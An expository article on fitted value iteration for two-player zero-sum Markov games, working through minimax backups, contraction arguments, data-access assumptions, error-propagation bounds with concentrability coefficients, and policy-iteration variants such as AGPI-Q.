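# Learning equilibria of zero-sum Markov games with fitted value iteration: the proofs and their assumptions about data

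## Zero-sum Markov games and the three ways of getting data

A zero-sum Markov game models two players who act, step after step, in an environment that changes in response to their actions. Whatever one player gains at a step, the other loses. Examples include pursuit and evasion, and the two-player football match on a small grid that Michael Littman used as a test problem in 1994. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) set out the model, and mathematicians and economists still call these games stochastic games. If only one player has choices to make, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in reinforcement learning (the study of how programs learn from reward by trial and error).

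Fitted value iteration is a much-studied way for a program to learn to play such a game well when it does not know the rules in advance or when the game has too many situations to list. The program estimates how much each situation is worth, improves the estimate by looking one step ahead from sampled situations, and uses regression to extend the result to situations it did not sample. Mathematicians have proved that this method comes close to an equilibrium after finitely many steps and samples. Most of these results assume something about where the samples come from, and how useful the proofs are in practice depends heavily on whether that assumption holds.

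### The game, its values and its equilibrium

At each step both players see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions. The maximiser picks $a$ from $A$ possible actions, and the minimiser picks $b$ from $B$. The maximiser receives the reward $r(s,a,b)$, the minimiser receives $-r(s,a,b)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one player's action has any effect at each state.

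A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In each state, the maximiser's policy $\mu$ assigns a probability to each of the $A$ actions, and the minimiser's policy $\nu$ does the same for the $B$ actions. Randomising matters because an opponent can often exploit a predictable move, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In the discounted form of the game, play goes on for ever and later rewards count for less. The value of a pair of policies from state $s$ is

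$$V^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, mention another reading: $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the game stops after any given step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the game then lasts 100 steps on average. In the finite-horizon form, play ends after exactly $H$ steps and rewards carry no discount, so $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the expected sum of the rewards from step $h$ to step $H$. Here a policy may depend on the step as well as the state, since a player with one move left has reason to act differently from a player with fifty. In either form, $Q^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ stands for the value when the players take $a$ and $b$ now and follow $\mu$ and $\nu$ afterwards.

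When the minimiser's policy $\nu$ is fixed, the maximiser faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a policy that solves it is a best response to $\nu$. Let $V^{\dagger,\nu}(s)$ be the maximiser's value when it plays a best response to $\nu$, and let $V^{\mu,\dagger}(s)$ be its value when it plays $\mu$ and the minimiser plays a best response to $\mu$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only its own policy.

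Learners rarely hit an equilibrium exactly, and the usual measure of how far they miss is the duality gap. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a sum of two parts:

$$V^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1) = \big(V^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1) - V^*(s_1)\big) + \big(V^*(s_1) - V^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)\big),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $V^*$ the equilibrium value. The part with $\nu$ in it is what the minimiser's policy concedes to an opponent who plays a best response, and the part with $\mu$ in it is what the maximiser's policy concedes. Neither can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and a pair whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. This is a stricter test than a win rate. A program can beat every opponent it has met and still have a large duality gap, because the gap measures its loss to an opponent who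 has studied it.

For a single payoff matrix, John von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that an equilibrium exists by showing that it makes no difference which player has to reveal its mixed strategy first. The theorem requires the payoff to be linear in each player's probabilities, and Ding points out that $V^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is generally not. A policy acts at every visit to a state and also changes which states come next, so its probabilities multiply one another. Shapley avoided this problem by solving one matrix at a time. His theorem, as Attia and Oliu-Barton state it, is that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a value and that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the short proof and the finite-horizon version, in which the optimal policies depend on the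 state and the step.

### One backup by hand

Suppose that the learner has some estimate $V$ of what each state is worth, right or wrong. At a state $s$ it can write down a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns whose entries look one step ahead:

$$M_V(a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s').$$

The minimax Bellman operator $T$ replaces $V(s)$ by the equilibrium value of that matrix game,

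$$(TV)(s) = \max_{p} \min_{q} \sum_{a,b} p_a\, q_b\, M_V(a,b),$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over the players' probability distributions on their actions. One such replacement is a backup.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, each player has two actions, and the next state is either $x$, with estimated value 2, or $y$, with estimated value 0. If both players choose their first action, the reward is 2 and the next state is $x$, so the matrix entry is $2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. If the maximiser chooses its first action and the minimiser its second, the reward is 0 and the next state is $y$, so the entry is 0. If the maximiser chooses its second action, the reward is 1 whatever the minimiser does. The next state is then $y$ if the minimiser chooses its first action, which gives an entry of 1, and $x$ if it chooses its second, which gives 2. The matrix therefore has the rows $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$.

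This matrix has no pure saddle point, meaning that in every cell at least one player would gain by switching. The maximiser can guarantee at most 1 by committing to a row, and the minimiser can't guarantee conceding less than 2 by committing to a column, so both have to mix. If the maximiser plays row one with probability $p$, it earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ against column one and $2(1-p) = 2 - 2p$ against column two. The smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at $p = 1/4$, and both are then 1.5. If the minimiser plays column one with probability $q$, it concedes $3q$ to row one and $2 - q$ to row two, which are equal at $q = 1/2$, where both are also 1.5. The backup therefore sets the value of the state to 1.5.

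The same matrix shows how the duality gap can reveal a weakness that the average payoff does not. If both players mix equally, the average payoff is 1.5, which is the equilibrium value. But a minimiser who knows that the maximiser is mixing equally can switch to column two and hold the payoff to 1. The duality gap is 0.5, all of it due to the maximiser's policy.

With more actions the crossing of lines becomes a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write it for the maximiser as follows, up to notation:

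$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \sum_a p_a M_V(a,b) \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_a p_a = 1, \qquad p_a \ge 0.$$

Checking single columns is enough, because the payoff against a mixture of columns is an average of the payoffs against each. The program has $A + 1$ unknowns, and standard methods solve it fast. A November 2026 result from OpenAI, reported in Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, also gives a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the entries have.

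### Why repeated backups converge

Suppose next that every entry of the matrix is off by up to 0.1. Adding 0.1 to all four entries adds 0.1 to the payoff of every pair of mixtures, so it raises the value to 1.6. Subtracting 0.1 from all four lowers the value to 1.4. Each entry of the disturbed matrix lies between the corresponding entries of these two matrices. Raising entries never lowers the value of a matrix game, a basic fact listed by Attia and Oliu-Barton, so the value of the disturbed matrix lies between 1.4 and 1.6.

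The equilibrium mixtures lack this guarantee. With rows $(2.9, 0.1)$ and $(1.1, 1.9)$, the value is still 1.5, but the maximiser's probability for row one drops from 0.25 to about 0.22. When two rows are nearly equal, an arbitrarily small change can switch the best choice entirely from one to the other. This is one reason the proofs track values and turn them into policies only at the end.

The step from here to convergence is short. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be two estimates that differ by at most $d$ at every state. The rewards in their two matrices are the same, and the remaining term averages the values of next states and multiplies by $\gamma$, so corresponding entries differ by at most $\gamma d$. By the argument just given, the values of the matrices differ by at most $\gamma d$ too. Hence

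$$\|TV_1 - TV_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference over all states. An operator with this property is a $\gamma$-contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a function that the backup leaves unchanged, and for $T$ that function is the equilibrium value $V^*$. To get the equilibrium policies, solve the matrix game at each state with $V^*$ in the entries.

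Shapley's value iteration starts from any $V_0$ and sets $V_{k+1} = TV_k$. After $K$ iterations, the error is at most $\gamma^K$ times the initial error (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Reducing the error to one hundredth of its initial value therefore takes at most 44 iterations with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

A small game from Renault's tutorial illustrates the process. It is restated here so that the final payoff comes once instead of forever. Each player has two actions. If both choose their first, the payoff is 0 and they play again. If they choose differently, the game ends and the maximiser receives 1. If both choose their second, the game ends with payoff 0. The matrix has rows $(\gamma V, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and its value is $1/(2 - \gamma V)$. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the iterates starting from zero are 0, 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661,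 and they approach the true value of 2/3. The error shrinks by a factor of at least three at each step. The contraction bound guarantees only that the error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ at each step, because it covers the worst case over all games.

For the finite-horizon game, $H$ backups give the exact values, so no limit is necessary. We set the value after step $H$ to zero. The first backup (without the discount) then gives the values at step $H$, the second gives those at step $H-1$, and so on.

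### Why two players with opposed rewards are the easy case

A backup requires a single value for each state, and a two-player zero-sum game has one. A matrix game may have many equilibria, but they all give the maximiser the same expected payoff $v$, because the maximiser's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least $v$ and the opponent's holds the maximiser to at most $v$. The payoff is still $v$ if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria.

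Without the zero-sum condition, neither advantage holds. Suppose two friends want to meet but disagree about where. Meeting at one café is worth 2 to the first friend and 1 to the second, meeting at the other is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but the payoffs differ, and value iteration gives the learner no good way to choose which to carry back to the previous state. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, cite a result by Zinkevich and co-authors that no value-iteration method can be relied on to find stationary equilibria in general-sum games.

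Equilibria of general-sum games are also harder to compute. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, including finding approximate fixed points of continuous functions. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that such an algorithm is unlikely. They also prove that finding approximate equilibria of general-sum games with many states is PPAD-complete, so adding states does not put the problem in a harder class. The restriction to two players matters too, since Zhang and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete for three-player zero-sum matrix games.

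### When the states are too many to list

Exact value iteration solves a linear program at every state in every iteration. Two players chasing each other on a 100 by 100 grid have 100 million joint positions. With five moves each, a table of $Q$ values has 2.5 billion entries. If positions are continuous, no table can hold them. Even when the table fits in memory, a learner that treats each entry separately must collect data for every entry, because it cannot use what it learns about one position to estimate values at nearby positions.

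So the learner picks its estimate from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape. In the version for state and joint action, fitted Q-iteration, iteration $k$ works from $n$ samples. Each consists of a state and joint action $(s_i,a_i,b_i)$ drawn from a sampling distribution $\sigma$, the reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'_i$. The learner solves the matrix game at each next state, with entries from its current estimate $Q_k$, to form a target, and then fits the targets by least squares:

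$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \mathrm{val}\, Q_k(s'_i,\cdot,\cdot), \qquad Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(s_i,a_i,b_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{val}$ is the equilibrium value of the matrix. Averaged over next states, the target equals the true backup of $Q_k$, so the regression estimates that backup from noisy samples. After $K$ rounds, the learner computes its policies from the final estimate.

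Solving a whole regression per round is more work than adjusting the estimate after each sample, but it is easier to analyse. Littman's minimax-Q algorithm adjusts the estimate after each sample, which requires solving one linear program each time. Littman ran it for a million steps on a football field of four by five cells. Lagoudakis and Parr remark that combining minimax-Q with function approximation would give it the same guarantees as single-agent Q-learning with function approximation, which are "essentially none". In 2019, Zhang and colleagues still considered its convergence with linear functions poorly understood.

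Regression introduces a difficulty that explains why the rest of the subject is mostly about data. The contraction argument controls the largest error over all states, but least squares controls only the average squared error under $\sigma$. The fit can be badly wrong at a state that $\sigma$ almost never produces while adding little to that average, and the next backup carries the error to every state from which play can reach that state. Proofs typically rule this out by requiring a bounded concentrability coefficient, which limits how much more often some policies visit a situation than the data do. Whether the learner can get such data depends on its access to the game.

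### A sampler, a dataset or live play

The strongest form of access is a generative sampler. The learner chooses any state and joint action, and the sampler returns a reward and a next state. A simulator that a programmer can set to any state is one example. The learner can then choose $\sigma$ freely, sample the same state and joint action many times, and sample states that sensible players would never reach.

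Often the learner has only a fixed dataset, such as match logs or the bids from old auctions, recorded while some pair of policies, called the behaviour policy, played the game. The learner cannot collect more data. The behaviour policy determines $\sigma$, so what the learner can learn depends on how widely that policy explored the game. Data are well-explored when their distribution gives enough weight to every state and joint action that any policies could reach.

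In online play the learner has neither a simulator nor a record. It starts at $s_1$, plays to the end, and starts again. It decides how to act, but it can see a state only by getting there. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, distinguish two situations of this kind. If the learner controls both players, it can aim for a small duality gap. If it controls one player against an arbitrary opponent, the opponent may keep whole regions of the game out of sight, and the goal becomes low regret, meaning a small total shortfall from what the learner could have secured against a best-responding opponent. (Their name for the case with both players under control is "offline", a word that most later papers reserve for fixed datasets.)

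A learner with a generative sampler can simulate online play by querying each state as it arrives there, and can also use the sampler to produce a dataset as needed. Neither online play nor a fixed dataset can simulate a generative sampler. In online play, for example, the learner cannot sample what happens in a state until it has found a way to reach that state.

That is the exploration problem. The learner has to reach a state to find out what it is worth, which may take a long run of particular actions, and until it has been there it has no reason to think those actions worthwhile. In a corridor of 20 rooms, each with one door leading onward and another leading back to the start, a learner that picks doors at random gets through about once in a million attempts. Any reward at the far end is missing from its data, and the regression will estimate the corridor as worthless however well it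 fits. With two players, the doors may open only for certain joint actions, so both players have to explore together even though their interests are opposed. The learner also has to keep exploring after play has settled down, because checking that a pair of policies is an equilibrium requires knowing what each player would get by deviating, and settled play contains no deviations.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues reviewed earlier work on learning in Markov games and found that, with one exception, it assumed either a sampling oracle (a generative sampler) or a well-explored behaviour policy, "effectively bypassing the exploration issue". This work includes the finite-time results for fitted value iteration in two-player zero-sum games. The exception they name is a 2017 algorithm by Wei and co-authors, which explores but estimates every transition probability explicitly and so works only when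 the states are few enough to list. The algorithm of Xie and colleagues explores with function approximation, but assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

The criticism describes the assumptions accurately, but it does not make any of the earlier proofs wrong. For a board game whose rules a computer can run from any position, a generative sampler is already available, and exploration in this sense is hardly an issue. The criticism also groups together two assumptions that differ considerably in practice. Anyone can check before starting whether they have a simulator that accepts arbitrary states. Whether a dataset is well-explored is harder to check, because it depends on which states the players could have reached. When the rules are unknown, the dataset cannot settle this, since it has no record of reachable states that were never visited.

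## Error-propagation proofs: how regression errors add up to distance from equilibrium

Every regression in fitted Q-iteration leaves some error, and the next round computes its targets from the fitted Q-function. Error-propagation proofs take the size of these errors as given and bound how far the final policies can be from equilibrium. The number of samples needed to make the errors small is a separate problem.

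### The loop and its errors

Each round draws $n$ transitions under $\sigma$ and solves the matrix game of the current estimate $Q_k$ at every next state to form the targets. It then fits $Q_{k+1}$ to these targets by least squares. The learner usually starts from $Q_0 = 0$. After $K$ rounds, it outputs policies $\mu_K$ and $\nu_K$ that play an equilibrium of the matrix $Q_K(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ in each state $s$.

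Solving matrix games is the only step specific to two players. A single agent would take the largest value in a list, but this learner solves a linear program for each sample. With 10,000 samples a round and 100 rounds, it solves a million linear programs, as many as Littman's minimax-Q solved on its small football field. The learner doesn't need to store a policy for every state, because it can solve a state's matrix game when play reaches that state.

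The error of a round is $e_{k+1} = Q_{k+1} - TQ_k$, the difference between the fitted function and the exact backup. It arises partly because the function class may contain nothing close to $TQ_k$, and partly because the regression uses only $n$ noisy targets. The proofs below don't distinguish between these two sources.

### The worst-case bound

Suppose that no regression is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at any state. To keep the formulas short, the derivation uses values of states, so that $V_{k+1} = TV_k + e_{k+1}$ with $\|e_{k+1}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Since $V^*$ is the fixed point of $T$, and $T$ is a $\gamma$-contraction,

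$$\|V^* - V_{k+1}\|_\infty \le \|TV^* - TV_k\|_\infty + \varepsilon \le \gamma\,\|V^* - V_k\|_\infty + \varepsilon.$$

Each round shrinks the old error by $\gamma$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$. With $d_k$ for the distance between $V_k$ and $V^*$ at the worst state, $K$ rounds give

$$d_K \le \gamma^K d_0 + \big(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{K-1}\big)\,\varepsilon .$$

The initial error dies out, and the sum in brackets stays below $1/(1-\gamma)$, so what remains is at most $\delta = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

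That bounds the error of the estimate. The loss from acting on it can be larger. Let $\mu$ be the maximiser's equilibrium policy in the matrix games built from $V_K$, and let $T_\mu$ be the backup in which the maximiser must play $\mu$ and the minimiser picks its best reply:

$$(T_\mu V)(s) = \min_b \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, M_V(a,b).$$

This operator is also a $\gamma$-contraction, and its fixed point is $V^{\mu,\dagger}$, the value that $\mu$ secures against a best response. Because $\mu$ is optimal in the matrix games for $V_K$, the two backups agree there: $T_\mu V_K = TV_K$. Inserting this common value between $V^*$ and $V^{\mu,\dagger}$ gives

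$$\|V^* - V^{\mu,\dagger}\|_\infty \le \|TV^* - TV_K\|_\infty + \|T_\mu V_K - T_\mu V^{\mu,\dagger}\|_\infty \le \gamma\delta + \gamma\big(\delta + \|V^* - V^{\mu,\dagger}\|_\infty\big).$$

The loss appears on both sides. Solving for it yields

$$\|V^* - V^{\mu,\dagger}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

When the policy comes straight from a $Q$ estimate, without one more look ahead, the same argument gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

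Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between $-10$ and $10$, a span of 20, and the bound on the loss is 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the span is 200 and the bound is 198, which excludes almost nothing even though each regression is accurate to half a percent of the range of the rewards. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at this discount, every regression would have to be accurate to about 0.00005 at every state. The same argument with the players exchanged bounds the loss of the minimiser's policy, so the bound on the duality gap, which is the sum of the two losses, is twice as large. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 396, although the gap cannot exceed 200.

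Lagoudakis and Parr, who first presented their results in 2002, instead bounded the loss using the Bellman residual, $\|TQ - Q\|_\infty$, which is the largest change that one more exact backup would make to the estimate $Q$. They proved that the estimate differs from the true values by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual, and that the policy derived from it loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual. They add that a closer analysis improves the second bound by a factor of $\gamma$. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives the version for state values, in which neither player can gain more than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual by deviating.

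These bounds have one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of two. If fitted value iteration settles, so that $V_K$ and $V_{K-1}$ are nearly equal, the residual of $V_K$ is about $\varepsilon$ and the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most about 2. The bound of 198 is for runs in which the estimates keep changing. It is hard to tell which case applies, because, as Lagoudakis and Parr point out in describing their results as "more motivational than practical", computing the residual over a large state space is essentially impossible.

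Lagoudakis and Parr believed that theirs were the first error bounds for approximate value functions in Markov games. But Patek (1997), in *Stochastic shortest path games*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, had already analysed approximate policy iteration in a wider class of games that includes the discounted ones. Patek's worst-case bound allows a further error $\varepsilon'$ in solving the matrix games, and the limiting loss is at most

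$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

So a linear-programming solver that stops early costs about half as much as a regression error of the same size.

### Whether the second factor is avoidable

Scherrer and Lesner (2012) showed in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that this bound is tight for value iteration. Their example has a single agent, but it also applies to games, because a single-agent problem is a game whose minimiser has only one action.

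The states form a line numbered $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In state 1 nothing happens. From any other state the agent can move one place down for free or stay put and pay a fee. Moving is always optimal, so the true value of every state is zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fee is close to 0.18 in states far up the line. In round $k$, the adversarially chosen errors are $-0.01$ at state $k$ and $+0.01$ at state $k+1$. Each backup carries the earlier errors up one state, where the new errors add to them. After many rounds the estimate is about $-0.1$ at state $k$ and $+0.1$ at state $k+1$. For an agent in state $k+1$, the estimated value of moving is then $0.9 \times (-0.1) = -0.09$, and that of staying is $-0.18 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = -0.09$. A policy that breaks this tie in favor of staying pays 0.18 a step forever, for a total discounted loss of 1.8, which equals the bound.

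The policy makes one modest mistake and repeats it for ever. Policies from earlier rounds make their mistakes in other states. Scherrer and Lesner therefore keep the last $m$ policies and play them in rotation, the newest first, then the one before it, and so on back to the newest. In the limit of many rounds, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}.$$

With $m = 1$ this is the old bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound falls from 198 with one policy to about 21 with ten and 3.1 with a hundred, and it approaches 1.98 as the number of policies grows. The regressions are the same, and the only extra requirement is memory to store old estimates.

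*On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies...* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016) extended several algorithms of this kind to zero-sum Markov games, again with better bounds. The extension is simple for value iteration because the argument needs only that each $T_\mu$ is a contraction, which remains true when the minimiser responds. The rotating policies also did better in experiments on generic test games called Garnets. In the same experiments, methods whose errors came from computing a best response did worse than methods whose errors came from regression, even where the best-response methods had better constants in their bounds, so choosing an algorithm by its bound alone can mislead.

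Finite-horizon games get this benefit automatically because their policies already depend on the step. If each of the $H$ regressions is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the maximiser loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. For a game of 100 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2, while the possible values span 200. Much of the size of the discounted bound thus comes from using one policy at every step.

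### From worst-case error to average error

All of this assumes that $\varepsilon$ bounds the error at every state, but least squares does not guarantee such a bound. Suppose that $\sigma$ draws a state $x$ with probability 1/10,000, and that the fit is wrong by 1 at $x$ and exact elsewhere. The root-mean-square error is then 0.01, while the worst-case error is 1. If play from every state leads to $x$ at the next step, one backup with $\gamma = 0.9$ produces an error of 0.9 at every state. The backup has reduced the worst-case error slightly, but the root-mean-square error has grown ninetyfold.

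Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved a bound that starts from average errors. They measure a function $f$ by its weighted norm,

$$\|f\|_{p,\sigma} = \Big(\sum_s \sigma(s)\,|f(s)|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which for $p = 2$ is the root-mean-square size under $\sigma$. The loss at the end may be averaged under a different distribution $\rho$, for example one concentrated on the starting positions of the game. Their theorem covers a range of norms. The case that matches least squares, with exact solutions of the matrix games, is

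$$\|V^* - V^{\mu_K,\dagger}\|_{2,\rho} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C}\;\max_k \|e_k\|_{2,\sigma} \;+\; \text{a term that vanishes as } K \text{ grows}.$$

Compared with the worst-case bound, an average has replaced the maximum over states, and the price is the factor $\sqrt{C}$.

$C$ is the concentrability coefficient. To define it, start the game from $\rho$ and let both players act as they like for $j$ steps, with a new policy at each step if they wish. Let $c(j)$ be the largest ratio they can bring about, at any state, between the probability of being there after those $j$ steps and the probability that $\sigma$ gives to that state:

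$$c(j) = \sup_{\mu_1,\nu_1,\ldots,\mu_j,\nu_j} \; \max_s \; \frac{(\rho P_{\mu_1,\nu_1} \cdots P_{\mu_j,\nu_j})(s)}{\sigma(s)}, \qquad C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{j \ge 1} j\,\gamma^{j-1} c(j).$$

Here $P_{\mu,\nu}$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the players use $\mu$ and $\nu$. The weights add up to 1, so $C$ is a weighted average of the $c(j)$. Under these weights, the average number of steps ahead is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

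The size of $C$ depends on the game as much as on the data. If dice decide most of what happens, so that no joint action makes any next state more than four times as likely as $\sigma$ does, then $c(j) \le 4$ for every $j$ and $\sqrt{C}$ is at most 2. In a deterministic game, the players can reach a chosen state with certainty, so if $\sigma$ is uniform over a million states, the ratio can be as high as a million and $\sqrt{C}$ can reach 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.9$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a root-mean-square error of about 0.003 when $\sqrt{C}$ is 2 and about 0.000006 when it is 1,000. If $\sigma$ gives no weight to some state that the players could reach, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. When the regression is over states and joint actions, the data must also cover the actions, and choosing them uniformly can multiply the coefficient by up to $A \times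 B$.

### How the proof works, and what is special to games

The proof compares functions state by state and averages only at the end. Perolat and colleagues split the final loss into the distance from $V^*$ to the exact backup of the last estimate, and the distance from that backup to the value the policy guarantees. They bound both distances with recursions over the rounds.

With a single agent, the backup for a fixed policy is affine, since it adds a reward to a discounted weighted average of the estimates. The backups of two estimates therefore differ by exactly $\gamma P_\mu$ times the difference between the estimates, and one can follow each error through the rounds by multiplying matrices. In a game this fails even when the maximiser's policy is fixed, because the minimiser's reply depends on the estimate. Suppose that the minimiser can send play to $x$ or to $y$, that the immediate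 reward is 0, and that $\gamma = 0.5$. The backup is 0 if the estimates for $x$ and $y$ are 2 and 0, and also if they are 0 and 2. If both estimates are 1, the average of the two cases, the backup is 0.5, whereas an affine operator would give 0.

Perolat and colleagues get round this by naming the minimiser's reply. Let $\tilde\nu$ be the minimiser's best reply to the equilibrium policy $\mu^*$ when the values of next states are $V_k$, and write $T_{\mu,\nu}$ for the backup with both policies fixed, which is affine. The maximiser can always fall back on $\mu^*$, so $TV_k \ge T_{\mu^*}V_k = T_{\mu^*,\tilde\nu}V_k$. And $\tilde\nu$ need not be the best reply when the values are $V^*$, so $V^* = T_{\mu^*}V^* \le T_{\mu^*,\tilde\nu}V^*$. Subtracting gives

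$$V^* - TV_k \;\le\; \gamma P_{\mu^*,\tilde\nu}\,(V^* - V_k)$$

at every state. The equality of the single-agent proof has become an inequality, but it points the right way and its right-hand side is linear. Similar steps, each with its own minimiser policy, handle the gap between the estimate and what $\mu_K$ secures against its best response.

Unrolling these inequalities leaves a double sum,

$$V^* - V^{\mu_K,\dagger} \;\le\; 2\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j \ge i} \Gamma^j\,|e_{K-i}| \;+\; \text{terms from the initial estimate},$$

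where $\Gamma^j$ stands for $\gamma^j$ times the transition probabilities of $j$ steps under some sequence of policy pairs. The inner sum runs on for ever because the final policy does, and may run into the same error again at every later step. If every $|e_k|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the weights add up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, the worst-case bound once more. To get the weighted version, average both sides under $\rho$. After $j$ steps the play visits no state more than $c(j)$ times as often as $\sigma$ does, so the average error that the play meets is at most $c(j)$ times the average error under $\sigma$. A convexity argument carries this over to squared errors, which is where the square root of $C$ comes from.

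In this sum, an error made $i$ rounds before the end has weight $2\gamma^i/(1-\gamma)$, so later errors matter more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error made 44 rounds earlier than another counts about a hundredth as much. A learner with a limited number of samples therefore does better if it fits the early rounds roughly and uses most of its samples in the last ones.

The supremum over both players' policies is needed because the policies in the proof change from round to round, depend on errors unknown in advance, and include best responses to whatever $\mu_K$ turns out to be. Perolat and colleagues avoid predicting these policies by allowing for all sequences of them. The resulting condition is severe, since it requires data on situations that arise only if both players play badly at the same time. When the minimiser has no choices, the theorem reduces to the known single-agent bound, so the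 severity is not an artefact of extending the proof to games, where two players have more ways to reach unusual states.

Perolat and colleagues prove the theorem only for finitely many states. It bounds only the maximiser's half of the duality gap, although for fitted value iteration the same proof with the players exchanged gives the other half. In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) also criticise the bounds for not accounting for how a least-squares fit behaves inside the loop. The theorem holds for errors of any size, but it is useful only if they stay small in every round. If the function class cannot represent the backups of its own members, one fit can make the next one harder. The assumption of Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires the class to contain, or nearly contain, the backup of each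 of its functions.

### Evaluating a policy for longer: AGPI-Q

Solving $n$ linear programs in every round is usually the expensive part of the loop. Perolat and colleagues proposed an algorithm, AGPI-Q (approximate generalised policy iteration with $Q$ functions), that gets more regressions out of each batch of linear programs. It works from a fixed set of $n$ transitions. In each round it solves the matrix game at every next state and stores the maximiser's equilibrium mixture $p_i$. It then keeps these mixtures and performs $m$ regressions in a row, with targets

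$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_b \sum_a p_i(a)\, Q(s'_i,a,b),$$

where $Q$ is the latest fit. Finding the minimum takes only a comparison of $B$ numbers. With $m = 1$ the algorithm is fitted Q-iteration, because the minimum against an equilibrium mixture is the equilibrium value.

A larger $m$ brings the estimate closer to the value that the current policy guarantees, so fewer rounds are needed, but it also gives errors more chances to enter. The bound for AGPI-Q contains the extra factor $(1-\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma)$, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 1 for $m = 1$, about 4.1 for $m = 5$, and 10 as $m \to \infty$. Perolat and colleagues suggest starting with a large $m$ and reducing it over the rounds. Their experiment with the bidding game Alesia shows the same trade-off between early speed and final error.

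### Policy iteration, and why the obvious version fails

As $m$ goes to infinity and errors go to zero, the algorithm becomes policy iteration for games, which Hoffman and Karp introduced in 1966. Each round computes the exact values that the maximiser's current policy $\mu$ secures against a best response, then improves $\mu$ by solving the matrix games with those values. The values never fall from one round to the next, and the method converges. But each evaluation means solving a full single-agent problem for the minimiser. Winnicki and Srikant cite a proof that the method can require on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ such problems, and Badger and colleagues note that it can be slower in practice than plain value iteration.

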